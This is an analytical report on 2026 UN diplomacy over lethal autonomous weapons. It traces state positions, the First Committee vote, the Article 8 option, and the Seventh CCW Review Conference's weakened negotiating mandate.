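None of the four texts convenes a negotiating conference. The Assembly's 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons did, which let states start writing a treaty within months. On autonomous weapons, the Assembly collected opinions, then held two days of talks, then sent the matter back to the CCW. That request carried only political weight, because the CCW is a separate treaty with its own members and the Assembly has no authority over it.

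A government could therefore vote yes in October 2026 and still oppose a treaty made in the Assembly or in an independent process. It might want the major military powers to take part, or want to keep its own power to block an outcome. A yes vote also did not commit anyone to a binding treaty, since the committee asked for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be legally binding. Some governments may also have expected Russia or the United States to block negotiations in Geneva anyway, and so seen no risk in voting for them in New York.

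Judging by the campaign's own figures, many of the 163 had probably not gone further than this. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW members. It later listed 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument, so at least 65 of the yes votes came from states not on that list. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch counted more than 120 countries that supported negotiating a treaty, which makes the gap smaller.

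In the First Committee that October, some supporters also used the Assembly to put pressure on the Review Conference that would meet in Geneva three weeks later. Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", and Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

Still, the resolution gained support when it called for negotiations, a much stronger request than the year before. Votes in favor in the First Committee rose from 156 in 2025 to 163 in 2026, and the number of opponents stayed at five. Most governments seem comfortable with negotiating, at least in the CCW.

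The Review Conference then agreed on more talks but left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters could now ask the Assembly itself to convene a conference. Such a resolution would probably win fewer than 163 votes, because it would lose the support of states that insist on the CCW. But it could lose 40 of those votes and still match the support that launched the nuclear talks.

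## How states responded, and what the CCW decided in November 2026

Governments on both sides have mostly stayed with the CCW. Many treaty supporters want the large military powers to take part, and several of those powers prefer the CCW because they can block a treaty there.

### States that resist binding rules

The United States made the most detailed case against a treaty. In a working paper dated 4 November 2026, it proposed that the expert group write a non-binding document, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It wanted a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026),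 a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Russia had previously opposed a binding agreement but had not published a position when the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, according to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Reuters report. The same summary groups Israel with Russia and the United States as military powers that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient.

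A Reuters story carried by FX Empire cited sources at the 2021 Review Conference who named India, Russia and the United States among the countries that questioned the need for a treaty. But India abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which Russia opposed.

The American position leaves more room for compromise than the Russian one. The United States would accept a written outcome if it were voluntary, so other states could bargain with it over the content. In November 2026, Russia would not agree even to "negotiate" a document whose legal status was still undecided.

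A voluntary document would have some value, because armed forces could adopt common standards for testing and human control years before enough states ratified a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023) told the expert group that a treaty would carry more weight than voluntary measures because it would create clear obligations. States could have both, but the expert group meets for only ten days a year, and opponents could cite finished guidelines as proof that a treaty was unnecessary.

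Japan prefers the CCW but does not share Russia's hostility to new rules. In 2024 it told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement. It asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions, and said that all the states with advanced technology needed to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this position, arguing that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. China abstained on the First Committee's resolution in October 2026, and Russia and North Korea voted against it.

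### Treaty supporters who stayed

In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". They proposed to start from the "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair had revised after each round of talks since 2024. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, records that the 42 called the text unfinished but a sufficient basis for negotiations.

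They also submitted the statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, Reaching Critical Will reported. Delegates had agreed in advance to a shortened format, so the group, the largest so far to offer negotiations, had no real opportunity to argue for them there.

Supporters kept asking for a protocol under the CCW through 2026. In a paper submitted to the Review Conference, the Non-Aligned Movement urged members to pursue a binding instrument under the convention. The seven countries that had proposed a protocol in October argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than hold another round of discussions first.

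Leaving earlier would have caused diplomatic problems for the states that wanted a treaty. The expert group had a mandate until 2026, and many of these states had helped to write the draft. If they had opened rival talks while the group was still working, Russia and the United States could have accused them of bad faith and blamed them for any failure in Geneva. Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that work elsewhere need not stop work in the CCW, which partly addresses this worry. But small delegations would have had to staff two sets of talks, and a state already committed to a ban elsewhere would have found it harder to present itself as open to compromise.

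### The appeal of a wider forum

States outside the CCW have the clearest reason to want talks elsewhere. They can attend as observers but have no part in its decisions, whereas a conference convened by the General Assembly would let them vote. But the expert group's chair did consult them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that he held an online meeting on the draft on 28 January 2026 for observers, including governments that had not joined the convention.

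Despite that interest, no government has offered to lead. After the 2021 Review Conference, FX Empire reported that Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN. Austria instead went to the General Assembly, where it sponsored the first resolution, and in 2026 both countries were among the seven that proposed talks inside the CCW.

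### Human Rights Watch asks the CCW again

Human Rights Watch had little faith in the convention after 2021, when its arms director at the time, Steve Goose, said the failed talks showed that "countries need to pursue a different avenue" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In May 2025, the Stop Killer Robots campaign still thought the consensus rule made the CCW unlikely to agree on a negotiating mandate, but it thought the expert group's work could help negotiators elsewhere (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

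Yet Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the CCW for such a mandate in a statement to the expert group's last session in September 2026. It urged members to adopt the draft text and then agree at the Review Conference to start negotiations. It still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a reference to human rights law, but said these changes could wait.

The group adopted a weaker text. According to 日本時事新聞, the final version asks states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit where and for how long they operate, and guard against people trusting the machine too readily. The ICRC complained that the experts had merely restated general principles of humanitarian law and left out a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, although many states supported one. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*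 (2026) that the group's report did not reflect all the progress made, but still considered it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

Timing seems to explain the change better than renewed trust in the CCW. The expert group had finished a text, its mandate was ending, and the next Review Conference would not meet until 2031. Nobody had offered to host talks elsewhere. The campaign had little to lose by asking the CCW once more, and a refusal would give hesitant governments a stronger reason to leave.

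Stop Killer Robots' August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), advised states that starting negotiations mattered more than the procedure or forum they chose. The campaign thought one year was enough to negotiate a treaty. In a later appeal, quoted by Løvold, it called a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or for an unspecified outcome, "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

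### The fallback in Article 8

The August briefing also describes a way to start negotiations under the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all members whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128), the Secretary-General must convene one. Every state may take part, including those outside the CCW.

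Supporters could plausibly reach 65, since the campaign had counted 66 CCW members as ready to negotiate. That leaves a margin of one, and a government that did not reply would in effect count against the proposal because the threshold is a majority of all members. Some of the 66 might also dislike a procedure designed to get around Russia and the United States.

Article 8 is less clear about whether the conference would need consensus to adopt a protocol. It provides for states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, with all states present taking full part. Governments adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that a protocol needs consensus too. They would be entitled to attend and argue this when states set the conference's rules. Supporters could reply that the article does not mention consensus.

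So Article 8 removes the veto over starting negotiations but may leave a veto over the result. Even if it does, it would give supporters their first conference with the agreed purpose of writing a protocol, and it would let states outside the CCW negotiate as equals.

### The Seventh Review Conference

States came to Geneva with three main proposals. The group of seven wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the mandate, had circulated a version with a longer timetable on 23 October. The United States wanted its voluntary document. Accounts by Løvold and 日本時事新聞 make it possible to compare these proposals with the final decision.

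| | Outcome | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, as it had at the expert group's meeting in March 2022. According to the final document, which does not name the states responsible, the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

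A clear majority nevertheless supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By midweek, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, compared with 130 in August. The lower figure probably covers only states that gave their view at the conference, since Swissinfo, excerpted by Ziegler, also reported that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of binding negotiations.

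The most detailed account of what followed is in Løvold's newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

Supporters then accepted weaker wording in stages. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then they dropped the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and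 restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

News reports differ over who was to blame, but their accounts are compatible. The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Swissinfo named the United States among the opponents of a mandate for a binding ban. The United States had opposed a protocol from the start, and Russia held out longest against the weaker wording. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked a protocol on its own, because Russia's refusal meant it never had to decide.

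Neither the US nor Russia has said much in public about the bargaining. Before the conference, a US State Department spokesman told Løvold, "We do not comment on ongoing negotiations", and Russia's mission in Geneva did not respond.

### The new mandate

Under the final document, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and explain how to put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

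This goes further than the group's earlier mandates. Members asked for "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now they want the instrument itself. UN bodies have used "elaborate" for drafting treaties, including the cybercrime convention of 2024, which began with a Russian-sponsored resolution, so the verb matters less than campaigners' anger over it suggests. The loss of the word "protocol" did more damage, because Russia and the United States can now take part in drafting for two years without accepting that the result should be binding.

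The timetable is a compromise. Members will receive the group's report three years before the Review Conference at which the United States wanted to present it, but the group will have only 20 days to write it, compared with 30 in Schialer's plan. The first session will run from 1 to 5 March 2027 and the second from 30 August to 3 September.

Any member can still block a treaty, because the text, the recommendation about its legal form and any protocol all need consensus.

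Treaty supporters could also have vetoed the new mandate in November. By the campaign's own standard, they should have, since the mandate does not specify a protocol or any other legal form. A single objection would have left the expert group without a new mandate and forced governments to decide whether to go elsewhere. None of them objected, apparently because they preferred weak talks with Russia and the United States to an open break.

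### Reactions

Officials who had helped to run the process welcomed the result. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it "a significant step forward". Thöni said the next phase would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026). His reading was hopeful, because Russia had just removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate.

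Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Sputnik reported that Verity Coyle, deputy director of the group's arms work, said afterwards that the technology was advancing rapidly and that the conference had failed to produce the urgent action needed for new rules. Stop Killer Robots complained that states had given no clear path to a binding instrument.

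The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. Brazil was one of the seven sponsors, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a new forum or asked for a conference under Article 8. The new mandate gives cautious supporters a reason to wait until 2028, much as the previous one gave them a reason to wait until 2026.
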